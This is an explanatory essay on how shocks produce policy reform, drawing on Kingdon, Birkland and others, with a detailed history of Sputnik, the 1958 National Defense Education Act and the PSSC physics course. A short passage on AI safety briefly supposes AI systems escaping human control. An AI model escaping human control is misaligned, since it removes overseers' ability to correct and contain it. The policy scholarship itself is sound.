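# External shocks and rapid reform in technical education and governance: from Sputnik to AI safety

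## How is a shock supposed to produce reform?

In the study of public policy, a shock is a sudden, widely noticed event from outside the normal policy process, such as an accident, an attack, a rival's success or a surprising scientific result. Large reforms often follow soon after. The standard American example is Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, and Congress passed a major education act within a year. Many people conclude from such cases that governments, universities and professions do not act on years of forecasts until a crisis comes, and then adopt whatever proposals happen to be available.

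The economist Milton Friedman wrote the best-known version of this argument in a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, which *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) reproduces. "Only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change," Friedman wrote, and what people do next depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought the job of economists like himself was to keep alternatives alive until politicians had no choice but to consider them. According to FEE, a free-market advocacy group, stagflation (high inflation and high unemployment together) undermined confidence in Keynesian policy, and the public turned to the alternatives that Friedman had spent years developing. Friedman and FEE are both describing a victory for their own side, so the example illustrates the claim but is weak evidence for it.

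There are two claims here: that reform requires a crisis, and that governments carrying out reform adopt proposals that have already been written. Either could be true without the other, since governments might adopt existing proposals without a crisis, or crises might be necessary but prompt new ideas each time. In *From crisis to reform*, Boin and 't Hart (2022) call the broader belief that crises lead to reform the "crisis-reform thesis". They describe its reasoning as follows. A disaster puts a whole society under stress, which reduces people's confidence that existing arrangements work and so weakens the power that rested on that confidence.

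### Kingdon's three streams

That is still vague about how stress leads to a statute. The political scientist John Kingdon proposed a mechanism in 1984, after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He built on the older "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers arise separately and come together partly by chance. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), some solutions in that model exist before they are matched to an issue they might address. Kingdon sorted these elements into three streams.

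The problem stream holds everything officials might worry about, which is far more than they can attend to. A problem gets their attention when a statistic such as the crime rate changes, when reports show that an existing programme is working badly, or when an event makes the problem hard to ignore.

The policy stream consists of proposals that researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts circulate, criticize and revise, usually for years. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, a proposal survives this "softening" if it looks workable, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost, is acceptable to the public and has some chance of winning elected politicians' support.

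The politics stream consists of the national mood as politicians perceive it, pressure from interest groups, and which party holds office. Reform often has to wait until an election changes the party in office.

A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, and most windows close before anyone has used them. Policy entrepreneurs are the people or groups who bring the three together by developing a proposal in advance and attaching it to a problem when the window opens. In Kingdon's words, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, add that entrepreneurs take personal, political or financial risks and have to build a team around the idea.

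In a recent American case, proposed solutions came before the shock. In December 2020 investigators disclosed that hackers had got into government and company networks through software made by the firm SolarWinds. Nine months earlier a federal commission on cybersecurity had published more than 80 recommendations. According to gabsherm's essay on AI policy, *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, Congress drew heavily on that list for a 2022 law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. On Kingdon's account, solutions more or less have to come first, because attention shifts faster than anyone can draft them. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may keep paying attention to a problem only if they know that a solution already exists. A shock that arrives before anyone has developed a solution should therefore produce speeches but little reform.

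The model is a flexible metaphor, and this weakness affects everything built on it. After any reform, a historian can find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood, and conclude that the streams met. Cairney and Zahariadis themselves ask whether anyone can define the concepts precisely enough to measure their effects.

### Which events count

Thomas Birkland narrowed Kingdon's term "focusing event". Kingdon had used it for disasters, for symbols that catch on (such as the CAT scanner, as an emblem of rising medical costs) and even for policymakers' personal experiences. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and he needed a definition that would let him count such events. His definition, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes in full, has five conditions. The event must be sudden and relatively rare.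 It must do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, and that harm must fall, or be able to fall, on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time.

According to DeLeo and colleagues, COVID-19 does not meet this definition because it spread slowly, experts had expected a pandemic, and the harm was not concentrated in a particular place. Sputnik fits fairly well because of the harm it suggested. Birkland's criteria also explain why aviation has more focusing events than road transport, even though flying is safer. A plane crash kills many people in one place at the same time.

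Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will focus. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper marked as work in progress, he concedes that the theory can only be applied in retrospect, from observed effects. His own studies looked for those effects in the two years after an event.

### Long calm, sudden change, fading interest

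Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to explain why the same institutions leave most policies almost untouched for decades and then occasionally overturn one, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) attributes it to scarce attention. Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small communities of specialists. Where one interest dominates such a community, it has a policy monopoly, protected by a flattering public image of the policy. Complaints are then absorbed with little change to the policy. Civilian nuclear power had such a monopoly while Americans associated it with progress and expertise.

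Then the image changes, and outsiders who had stayed away decide that the issue concerns them. Their arrival attracts others, and the issue moves to Congress as a whole, where small causes can now have large effects. Federal crime policy followed this pattern in the late 1960s. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings rose together during a period of urban disorder. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues could not say which of the three trends was the main cause.

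A burst of policy change does not need a big event. Baumgartner and Jones compare policy to a sandpile, where grains fall one at a time and an occasional grain sets off a landslide. American nuclear power is an awkward case for the view that shocks cause reform. Birkland, citing Baumgartner and Jones's history, notes that the old monopoly over nuclear policy had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant, which many people think killed the industry.

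Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle, from 1972, describes what comes after the burst. It has five stages: a problem exists but few people notice; the public discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it; people realise what real progress would require; interest gradually declines; the issue remains but gets little attention. If Downs was right, reformers have limited time, and the obvious strategy for opponents is to delay until the public sees what reform would require. Birkland describes this same contest between a side that rushes and a side that stalls.

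Institutions can survive the loss of public interest that Downs describes. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) reports that government reorganisation peaked during the period of greatest public concern or immediately after it. By the time people lose interest, there may be a new agency with staff and a budget. Baumgartner and colleagues think such institutions can maintain a new equilibrium long after the public has moved on. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The Act substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills.

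### Four things a shock can do

It is still unclear what the shock itself contributes. It might reveal new facts, draw attention to a problem, shift power or provide a pretext, and the resulting reforms should differ in each case.

If the event teaches people something, investigation should come before legislation, and the new rules should address the cause that investigators found. Birkland's criterion for learning, which Boin and 't Hart quote, is similarly that policy changes address the proximate causes of the failure that the event revealed. The reform should also differ from what people were proposing the year before. Clear examples seem hard to find. Birkland once assumed that events bring new information, but he largely withdrew that assumption in his 2019 paper. In fields where accidents recur, another accident adds little new information. Even before the attacks of 11 September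 2001, aviation specialists knew that airport screening was lax and that attackers might rush a cockpit. Petridou and colleagues partly defend the idea that events bring new information, on the grounds that facts familiar to specialists may be new to decision-makers.

If the shock only raises attention, nobody needs to learn anything new. A known problem becomes a priority, and officials quickly assemble the reform from existing drafts. The reform's quality depends on which drafts are available, and its scope may extend beyond the problems the shock exposed. After the 2001 attacks, Congress addressed passenger screening and cockpit doors, as one might expect, but Birkland found that the debate also covered bomb detection, checks on airport workers and many other measures, most of which had been issues in aviation security for years. Most proposals that have not passed by the time interest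 fades should fail.

A shift of power has more lasting effects. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008), in *Conclusions*, observe that a crisis can strip existing relationships of authority of their legitimacy, and Baumgartner (2012) expects significant change when the status quo loses credibility just as a powerful set of new ideas gains it. The sign of such a shift is a change in who decides, such as a new regulator, a committee losing its exclusive control, or a profession losing the right to police itself. American nuclear policy changed in this way in the 1970s, although no single shock caused it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a mandate to promote civilian nuclear power. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, existed more to regulate it, and several congressional committees now had a say.

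A pretext is an event that gives cover for something its backers wanted anyway. If an event was a pretext, we would expect the measure to have little connection to the event's cause, and its backers to show little interest in an inquiry. Petridou and colleagues recall how George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the climate after September 11 to argue that Saddam Hussein was tied to al-Qaeda, which helped lead to the invasion of Iraq. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened police and intelligence powers, is harder to classify. Congress passed it within weeks, more than a year before the official commission on the attacks was created, and Birkland says the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. But raised attention also produces fast laws made from old drafts. A more useful test is whether the measure would plausibly have prevented or limited the event. Stronger cockpit doors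 easily meet that test, the Iraq war does not, and people still argue about whether the PATRIOT Act does.

The same event can do several of these things at once, and which one dominates depends partly on whose account of it prevails. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, in *Crisis exploitation*, describe governments and their critics competing to interpret an emergency in ways that protect themselves and advance the policies they already favour. The public will see much more to reform if it accepts that the event was a symptom of deeper failure than if it blames bad luck or a foreign power. The nuclear industry told Congress that Three Mile Island was a success because the backup systems had worked. After American school shootings, people have offered so many competing explanations (guns, video games, parents, school funding) that huge attention has often led to no policy change.

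### Why training moves more slowly than law

Reform can change governance (laws, regulators and technical standards) or training (curricula, teachers, degrees and licences). The theories above come almost entirely from studies of governance. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) counted 334 articles applying Kingdon's framework between 2014 and 2022, of which 27% concerned health, 25% governance and 6% education. Since "education" covers schooling of every kind, the share on training technical specialists must be smaller still.

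A shock is likely to change technical education more slowly than it changes law. A legislature can change a law in weeks. Changing what engineers know requires deciding what they should learn, writing the courses, finding or training teachers, admitting students and waiting for them to graduate. If a university needs two years to design and staff a new four-year degree, its first graduates finish six years after the decision, and they are still beginners. Money shortens some of these steps, but nobody can train students before there are teachers. The main way to avoid this delay is to offer short courses to people who already have most of the skills.

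The other difficulty is that national governments often have limited control over the institutions they want to reform. In the United States, local authorities run public schools under state oversight, and Birkland points out that the federal government can fund and encourage but has few strong tools. After the shootings, Congress used the powers it had to impose harsher penalties and fund school security and violence prevention. Universities largely set their own curricula, and professional bodies often have a large say in licensing, so a national government that wants more specialists will tend to pay for them. But DeLeo and colleagues warn that many laws passed after disasters just send more money to existing institutions without examining whether their programmes work.

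Birkland's two-year period is sensible for detecting a new statute but too short for judging a degree programme, because it would include the appropriation but not the graduates. By the time students graduate, the public may be well into Downs's fourth stage, when interest declines, and the programme has to survive on whatever support it has won from universities, employers and budget officials.

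### The case of AI safety

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether because people misuse them, for instance to attack computer networks or develop weapons, or because the systems escape human control. Much of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, which a handful of companies make. The field has a governance side (laws, regulators, testing) and a training pipeline (the courses, fellowships, degrees, mentors and jobs that turn students into working specialists). Some people in the field expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", an AI incident that does limited harm but makes people take a much larger risk seriously. In an essay, gabsherm starts from a milder hypothesis, that advocates would have more influence after a crisis if they prepared their proposals and relationships beforehand.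 gabsherm also suggests that AI may be a hard case. Campaigners on most issues can lose and try again years later against roughly the same danger, but AI capabilities may have changed completely by then.

### What would count as evidence

Because Friedman says "only", a single large reform in quiet times would refute his claim, although he includes "perceived" crises, so a defender could reply that somebody must have perceived one. A weaker claim worth testing is that most major changes follow shocks and would have come much later or not at all without them. Boin and 't Hart report that crisis researchers regard crises as neither necessary nor sufficient for policy change, but crises could still make it a good deal more likely. Birkland similarly holds that events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but do not create new policies by themselves.

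The best evidence that a shock produced reform would be a proposal that was blocked for years and passed soon after the event, with officials who had opposed it changing their position and citing the event as their reason. The evidence would be stronger if similar proposals stayed blocked in places where the shock had less force. In training, the numbers of enrolments, funded places or new courses should depart from their earlier trend once institutions have had time to respond. Growth that began before the shock and continues at the same rate is evidence against the claim, however famous the event. Major reforms that grew out of ordinary lobbying, elections or slowly accumulating statistics also count against it, as does a series of alarming events after which no reform followed.

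It is fairer to pick shocks by features that were visible at the time, as Birkland's definition allows, and then count how many led to reform. Anyone who starts with famous reforms and looks back for a trigger will find one. With AI, it is harder than usual to tell whether a shock led to reform, because the models improve and spread steadily, which would give legislators and universities reasons to act even if nothing ever went wrong. Alarming AI news is also now so frequent that almost any law or fellowship will have appeared shortly after some of it.

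## What did Sputnik change, and what was already under way?

When Sputnik launched on 4 October 1957, Congress had already been arguing about federal money for schools for about a decade, and a group of physicists had spent most of a year rewriting the high-school physics course on a government grant. The usual account starts with the launch: Americans learned from Sputnik that their schools had fallen behind, and Congress responded with the National Defense Education Act of 1958.

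### The deadlock before 1957

States and local districts paid for American public schools, and in the early 1950s they were short of money. The postwar baby boom was filling classrooms, and teachers earned little. Education groups wanted federal grants for buildings and salaries. In the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), an oral-history interview, Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, recalled that the Senate would pass bills for such grants, sometimes by two to one. He said the bills would then die in the House, either in the education committee or in the Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the floor.

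McClure blamed the failure of federal school-aid bills on "Reds, race, and religion". The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned that federal money would bring federal control of local schools. Representative Adam Clayton Powell would propose an amendment against racial discrimination, and the bill would lose its Southern votes. Catholics wanted a share of the money for church schools, which Protestant organisations opposed. McClure worked for Democrats who wanted these bills, so this account of their opponents is unkind, but the bills' failure is a matter of record.

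Proposals for federal aid to college students were also failing before Sputnik. The G.I. Bill of 1944 had paid for veterans to attend college, and universities hoped Congress would help other students too. According to Douglass (1999), in *The Cold War, Technology and the American University*, some 50 bills for student loans or scholarships were introduced in Congress in 1956, and all failed. Carl Elliott, an Alabama Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on education, wanted federal scholarships. On 28 October 1957, a House education subcommittee was in Eau Claire, Wisconsin, hearing a University of Minnesota official describe the demand for student loans. Three and a half weeks after the launch is quick for a travelling hearing, so the subcommittee had probably planned it before Sputnik.

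Other people were attacking what the schools taught. Supporters of "life-adjustment" education, a movement of the 1940s, believed that most teenagers would gain more from practical lessons about work, health and family life than from academic subjects. The historian Arthur Bestor replied in *Educational Wastelands* (1953) that schools were giving up on intellectual training. McClure partly agreed with Bestor, and complained that schools taught "soft stuff" while the Soviet Union spent heavily on mathematics and science.

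Specialists were already comparing the United States with the Soviet Union before Sputnik, so they learned little about Soviet schools from the launch. The researcher Nicholas DeWitt had documented how much the Soviets were investing in technical education, and McClure recalled that Senate hearings had touched on Soviet scientific progress well before the launch.

### A physics course that started early

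The best-known curriculum project of the Sputnik era began eleven months before the satellite's launch. Jerrold Zacharias, a physicist at MIT, thought high-school courses prepared students poorly for a society that depended on science. Fewer than a quarter of high-school students took physics, and those who did mostly memorised facts and formulas. French recounts in *Setting new directions in physics teaching* that Zacharias copied the method that had produced radar during the war, putting a large team of very good people on one problem. The Physical Science Study Committee (PSSC) brought schoolteachers and education specialists together with leading physicists such as Hans Bethe and Edward Purcell. In November 1956 it received $300,000 from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress had created in 1950 to support basic science.

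The committee held its first big planning meeting on 10–12 December 1956 and made some cautious choices. Members believed a two-year course would be better, but they settled on one year because schools were more likely to accept it. They designed it for students who already chose physics, most of them academically strong and heading for college. Within those limits they were ambitious. They dropped traditional topics such as sound, built the course around the atomic picture of matter, and wanted students to reason from their own experiments.

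PSSC did not specifically aim to produce more scientists and engineers, although people later remembered it as an answer to a Soviet lead in technical manpower. Eight schools were trying out the materials in the 1957–58 school year, and Zacharias liked to point out that the work was well under way before Sputnik's launch.

The change after Sputnik was in funding. PSSC's budget rose quickly to about $1 million a year and stayed there for roughly five years. French credits Sputnik with a powerful push to government and private funding, both for PSSC and for similar projects in other sciences. The comparison with the first $300,000 is rough, because that was a starting grant and the project would have needed more money anyway as it moved from planning to films, laboratory equipment and teacher training. Natural History's *Fellow Traveler* reports that the NSF's whole budget tripled right after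 Sputnik, but that figure includes research, so it is a poor measure of spending on school courses.

### Eleven months of bargaining

McClure saw the launch as a chance to get past the House. In a memo to Lister Hill, the Alabama Democrat who chaired the committee, he suggested presenting an education bill as a defence bill. The memo's exact date is unclear. The Senate's web page, which STS Infrastructures quotes, dates it to the day of the launch. McClure recalled that Hill was in Europe at the time and that the staff had a full list of proposals by mid-December, "three or four weeks later", which would put the start of the work in November.

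The staff moved fast. They asked scientific societies, engineers, language teachers and lobbyists what the government should do, and dropped whatever could not pass. Elliott was working along the same lines in the House, and the two offices drafted the essentials together at a meeting in Montgomery, Alabama. McClure was proud of the idea but admitted that somebody else would probably have had it a week later. Accounts differ on who named the bill. McClure claimed to have invented the name, which he called "horrible", while the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center credits Hill and Elliott with renaming the bill.

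President Eisenhower was much less alarmed than Congress. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007) reports that he knew American intelligence agencies were exaggerating Soviet strength, and that the United States could have launched a satellite first if it had combined its civilian satellite project with its secret missile programme. On 15 October Eisenhower met a committee of scientific advisers, including Zacharias, and asked whether the Soviets were overtaking American science. The physicist I. I. Rabi answered that the United States still had advantages but that the Soviets had great momentum. James Killian, the president of MIT, said the country needed leadership more than money. Three weeks later Killian became the first presidential science adviser.

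The pressure to act grew further in December, when an American Vanguard rocket meant to put a satellite into orbit exploded on the launch pad in public view. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare meanwhile wrote its own education bill. McClure thought the two bills were similar because their drafters had consulted the same people. By July 1958 they had largely merged. According to the House Committee on Education and Labor's report *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958), the House bill contained all of the department's corresponding proposals and added two, for student loans and for research on educational television and film. Eisenhower therefore did not oppose the act, though he resisted panic and wanted a limited programme.

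The main fight was over scholarships. The House committee's version would have paid for about 23,000 new scholarships a year, each worth between $500 and $1,000. House members attacked them as socialism and a waste of money, and the bill lost the scholarships but kept the loans. McClure believed that Elliott had planned this, letting opponents exhaust themselves on one title so that they would barely read the others. That may be true, but an ally would also describe a lost vote this way.

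Supporters of general school aid also tried to use the opening. The Senate rejected an amendment that would have added annual grants for building public schools, a result in line with the president's position, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Voteview also records that the House voted 259 to 110 on 19 August to negotiate a final text with the Senate. The act became law on 2 September 1958.

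### What the act contained

In the U.S. Congress's *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, most programmes ran for four years, from the fiscal year ending in June 1959 to the one ending in June 1962. The statute sets out how much Congress could spend on each:

| Title | Purpose | Four-year sum named in the statute |
|---|---|---|
| II | Loans to college students | $295 million |
| III | Equipment and state support for teaching science, mathematics and languages | $300 million |
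| IV | Graduate fellowships | No fixed sum |
| V | Testing and guidance in schools | $88 million |
| VI | Language centres and teacher institutes | Up to $61 million |
| VII | Research on television, film and other media | $18 million |
| VIII | Training for technicians | $60 million |

These total $822 million. Congress also allowed up to $25 million in loans to colleges that could not afford their share of the student loan funds.

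Under Title II, each college ran its own loan fund, with the government supplying up to nine-tenths of the capital. Students in financial need could borrow up to $1,000 a year and $5,000 in total. Repayment began a year after they left full-time study, and they paid 3% interest from then on. Anyone who went on to teach full-time in a public school could have up to half the debt cancelled, 10% for each year of teaching. Colleges had to give special consideration to strong students who wanted to teach and to those with ability in science, mathematics, engineering or a modern language, but needy students in other subjects, such as history, could also get loans.

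Title III helped public schools buy laboratory equipment, audio-visual aids and printed materials other than textbooks. States had to match the federal money for equipment dollar for dollar. Private non-profit schools could get loans for the same purposes, so the bill helped them without including grants to church schools.

Title IV provided 1,000 graduate fellowships in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three. It did not limit them to science and engineering, although Douglass describes them that way. A university had to show that its graduate programme was new or expanding, and that the programme would help train college teachers and spread graduate education around the country. Congress was worried about who would teach the baby boomers when they reached college.

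Title V paid states to test secondary-school pupils, identify the most able and steer them towards college. It also paid for courses to train school counsellors. Congress evidently thought the country was losing talented people well before college, and the House committee complained that many thousands of very able pupils never went to college.

The House committee estimated a total of $840 million over four years for a version of the act that still included scholarships. Krettek's *A Report from Washington*, a contemporary account for librarians, gives $887 million. The fellowships probably account for much of the difference between that figure and $822 million. If every fellow had received the full stipend and every university the maximum payment, the fellowships would have added about $56 million over the four years, before allowances for dependants. All of these figures are ceilings or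 estimates, and Congress had to appropriate the money separately. Krettek puts its first appropriation at $40 million, compared with about $177 million in sums named for that first year.

Section 102 of the National Defense Education Act addressed the old fear of federal control by barring federal officials from directing any school's curriculum, administration or staff. Yet most Title III money was available only for science, mathematics and modern languages, and a state that wanted it had to submit a plan for those subjects. Federal officials said this left the decisions to the states, but opponents were right that it at least strongly influenced those decisions.

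The loyalty provisions, which were added late, show how hurried legislation can carry a measure that would attract more attention on its own. Anyone receiving a payment or loan had to swear allegiance to the United States and sign an affidavit that they did not believe in overthrowing the government by illegal means or support any organisation that did. According to McClure, a Republican staff member proposed the requirement at the end of the committee's work to impress Senator Barry Goldwater. Hill accepted it, expecting to get rid of it later, but the House liked it and it stayed. Harvard, Yale and Columbia were furious, and when Senator John F. Kennedy tried to remove it in the next session, the Senate sent his proposal back to committee.

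### What was ready and what was new

Kingdon's three streams fit this history well. Nearly all of the proposals existed before October 1957. Members of Congress had introduced many loan and scholarship bills, Zacharias was testing a physics course, and the professional societies could tell McClure's colleagues within weeks what they wanted. McClure called the bill "a collection of proposals from all sorts of people". No one had the whole act ready, but the staff could assemble it in two or three months because the parts were familiar.

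Sputnik had more effect on how the problem was defined. Before the launch, the problem was seen as crowded classrooms and badly paid teachers, which called for buildings and higher salaries. Afterwards, it was seen as a shortage of trained scientists, engineers and linguists in a contest with the Soviet Union. Laboratory equipment and college loans were more obvious remedies for that shortage than new classrooms were. The Senate rejected construction grants in the middle of the Sputnik alarm, which suggests that the new definition determined which old proposals could pass.

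Sputnik also changed the politics of federal aid to education. Douglass describes supporters of aid joining forces with critics of the schools, who now had a dramatic example of what poor teaching might lead to. For Hill and Elliott, both Southern Democrats, a defence bill was a way to support education without another fight over segregation. That fight was hard to avoid at the time, because the desegregation of schools in Little Rock, Arkansas, had dominated the news in September. McClure recalled that when a Republican on the Senate committee asked whether some of the money would reach church schools, Senator James Murray shamed the questioner into dropping the subject.

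In research, Sputnik sped up growth that had already begun. By Douglass's figures, federally funded research at universities rose from $169 million in 1955 to $229 million by early 1957. But Rigden notes that in 1957 the defence secretary cut support for basic research by 10%, and that the Air Force and Navy were preparing to cancel 600 research projects. So Sputnik may have prevented a reversal as well as speeding up growth.

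It is harder to find anything in education that Sputnik created. The presidential science adviser was a new post, but the committee behind it had existed since 1951 and had been largely ignored. Even the idea that education was part of national defence was old. In *The First Line of Defense*, Ponte (2016) traces it through both world wars and Korea, and identifies what may be the first federal student loans, made during the Second World War. Ponte therefore treats the 1958 act as the end of a long process. By that account, McClure used a well-known argument when people were ready to hear it.

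### The Sputnik myth

The policy analyst David Goldston called the standard story of Sputnik a fable in a 2008 column for *Nature*. He was worried about scientists who kept asking for another "Sputnik moment" because they believed only a crisis would bring them money. Goldston points out that research spending was already rising before 1957, and that most of the increase afterwards went to defence and space, with more for development than for research. Later growth in science and education budgets was at least as large and came from ordinary politics, including Lyndon Johnson's domestic programmes and worries about economic competition. This is good evidence against the view that reform requires a crisis, but weaker evidence on whether this particular act needed one.

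Twight (1994), in *Origins of Federal Control Over Education*, makes the harsher charge that the crisis was a "sham" and that politicians used it to sell a federal programme they already wanted. Twight opposes federal involvement in schools, but some of the quotations in the paper are awkward for the act's supporters. One congressman, Frank Thompson, called the act "a bill having a gimmick in it". The physicist Edward Teller testified about a present emergency, then said the United States was ahead of the Soviets in most scientific fields. The commissioner of education thought grave danger might be 10 or 15 years away.

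Twight is right about how the bill was sold, and McClure more or less boasted of it, but "sham" goes too far. Someone could believe that the United States was ahead in 1958 and still worry that the Soviets, who were training large numbers of engineers, would overtake it by 1970. Rabi told Eisenhower almost exactly that in private, with no audience to frighten. Public alarm was also real, whatever well-informed senators thought, and that alarm is what made the bill hard to oppose.

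The act does look like a weak lesson to draw from Sputnik. If reform after a shock should address the cause of the failure, the obvious remedy was to reorganise the American rocket programmes, since Eisenhower knew that organising them differently could have put a satellite up sooner. Better school physics in 1950 would have made little difference by 1957. The attention Sputnik drew explains the act better than any lesson learned from it, and those who had wanted federal aid for years used Sputnik partly as a pretext.

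### Without the satellite

PSSC would almost certainly have produced its course without Sputnik, because it already had money, a plan and schools willing to test the course. With a smaller budget, it might have made fewer films and trained fewer teachers, and the parallel projects in other sciences would probably have started later. Federal research spending would probably have kept growing, but more slowly and with more interruptions.

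Sputnik did, however, move the House to approve the education act after years of resistance. Voters had elected that House in November 1956, so new members cannot explain the change. Nor can the choice of modest, targeted aid over general grants, because the loan and scholarship bills of 1956 had also been targeted. A recession that began in 1957 may have made spending more attractive. Neither the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 nor the Korean War had led to an education act. Sputnik probably had more effect because it combined a visible Soviet success with a ready explanation in the schools.

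Estimates of how long the delay would otherwise have been depend on how one interprets the 1960s. McClure claimed that the act ended principled opposition to federal aid. But the interviewer pointed out that Kennedy's education bill failed, and McClure conceded that little passed until Johnson took over. Twight notes that conflict over desegregation blocked education bills from 1959 until the Civil Rights Act of 1964 settled whether segregated institutions could receive federal money. After large Democratic gains in that year's elections, Congress passed a much broader school-aid law in 1965 without any new foreign shock.

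That suggests Sputnik brought forward federal loans and support for science teaching by perhaps five to seven years. The gap could have been longer if the 1965 law depended on the 1958 precedent, as Goldwater's warning about a camel's nose in the tent implied. A later law would also have looked different. Legislators built the 1965 law around poor children, and they had little apparent reason to single out physics laboratories or pay for centres to teach rare languages.

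## Did the Sputnik-era reforms work, and did they last?

Reformers after Sputnik achieved some of their aims much better than others. Students in the new science courses learned somewhat more than students in ordinary ones. Use of the PSSC physics course grew quickly and then declined. Universities trained physicists so fast that by 1971 about twenty people were competing for each job advertised through the profession's placement service. The student loans, which had little to do with satellites, lasted longer than almost anything else in the 1958 National Defense Education Act.

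### What students learned

PSSC was the first of several new science courses. By the end of the 1960s schools could also choose new courses in chemistry, biology and elementary science, written by separate teams that had little contact with each other. The teams tried out their own drafts in classrooms, but nobody organised an independent national evaluation of what students learned. Instead, researchers ran many small studies comparing students in new and traditional courses. Other researchers later pooled the results statistically in meta-analyses.

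*The effects of new science curricula on student performance* (Shymansky, Kyle and Alport, 1983) pooled 105 experimental studies covering 27 new curricula and more than 45,000 students. The average student in a new course did better than 63% of the students in traditional courses, compared with the 50% expected if the new courses had made no difference.

The studies used different tests, so researchers could not average the marks directly. In such cases, they convert each result into an effect size, the difference between the two groups' average marks divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual marks vary. On a test with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, an effect size of 0.34 is a difference of 34 points. If marks follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves a student from the middle of the traditional group to about its 63rd percentile.

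In Shymansky, Hedges and Woodworth (1990), *A reassessment of the effects of inquiry‐based science curricula of the 60's*, Shymansky and two statisticians reanalysed the research with better methods. The mean effect fell from 0.34 to 0.25 standard deviations, which meant that the average student in a new course did better than about 60% of the comparison group. The earlier analysis had found significant gains in seven groups of outcomes, but this one found them in only four: achievement, process skills (such as observing and measuring), problem solving and attitude to science. The most surprising earlier result was an apparent gain of 0.25 standard deviations in reading, mathematics and other subjects, but in the re-analysis that figure was −0.10.

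An effect of 0.25 is small by the rule of thumb that psychologists long used. *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020) argues that this rule is too demanding for education and proposes benchmarks based on what real programmes achieve. According to the Center for Global Development, a research organisation, Kraft examined nearly 750 randomised trials, found a median effect of 0.1, and suggested calling anything from 0.20 upwards large. *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft, 2023) reports that 36% of trial results are below 0.05. An effect of 0.25 is large by these benchmarks, but the comparison favours the 1960s courses, because the benchmarks come from randomised trials with standardised tests, whereas older curriculum studies often compared existing classes and used whatever test the researcher preferred.

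The results depend a good deal on the choice of test. PSSC's own team wrote examinations for the course. A student who had spent weeks studying waves in a tray of water would do better on questions about waves than one whose teacher had spent the time on levers. In *Comparing Curricula*, Walker and Schaffarzick (1974) reviewed comparisons in several school subjects and concluded that different curricula mostly produce different patterns of achievement, with students doing best on tests that match their own course.

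Weinstein, Boulanger and Walberg (1982), in *Science curriculum effects in high school*, checked for this problem in 33 studies of about 19,000 students in the United States, Britain and Israel. They found an overall effect of 0.31 and no significant difference between tests that favoured one kind of course and tests that did not. This is only mildly reassuring, because even the overall effect barely reached statistical significance, and with so few studies they could easily have missed a real difference between types of test.

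Marks in a later course that neither group's teachers had designed might be a fairer measure. *PSSC +- (c)*, a discussion on a physics mailing list, quotes the summary of a study that compared marks in beginning college physics, holding ability and earlier achievement constant. Students who had taken PSSC did about as well as those who had taken traditional physics, though Zacharias would have hoped for more. The college courses were probably fairly traditional, so PSSC students may have learned a different kind of physics without getting lower marks later.

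These studies support a modest gain. The figure of 0.25 is probably somewhat high, because of the tests and because the first teachers to try a new course tend to be unusually keen. The second problem grew as the courses spread.

### How far the physics course spread

Eight schools tried out PSSC with 300 students in 1957–58. According to French, nearly 600 schools were teaching it to about 25,000 students two years later, and by the late 1960s it reached well over 100,000 students a year. About 500,000 Americans took high-school physics each year around 1960, so roughly 5% of them were taking PSSC. If the total stayed about the same, at least a fifth of physics students were taking the course at its peak.

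Publishers also brought out the PSSC textbook in 17 languages. A former UNESCO official told French that the Russian edition ran to 57,000 copies, enough for every physics teacher in the Soviet Union. The Russian edition slightly complicates the usual account of PSSC as an answer to Sputnik.

At home, the course failed to draw more students into physics. French reports that about 25% of high-school graduates had taken physics in 1955, and only about 15% by the mid-1980s. The share of physics programmes using PSSC had also fallen, by about half or perhaps more. The number of Americans finishing high school roughly doubled over those thirty years, so about as many teenagers were taking physics at the end as at the beginning. The share of graduates who had taken physics later recovered, and was above a third by the 2010s.

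PSSC's difficulty is often used to explain physics enrolment, but it can't be the whole explanation. Its designers aimed it at students already choosing physics, and the argument is that it was too hard for everyone else. A few years later, another team designed Harvard Project Physics to attract those other students. Teachers liked it, but enrolment hardly changed.

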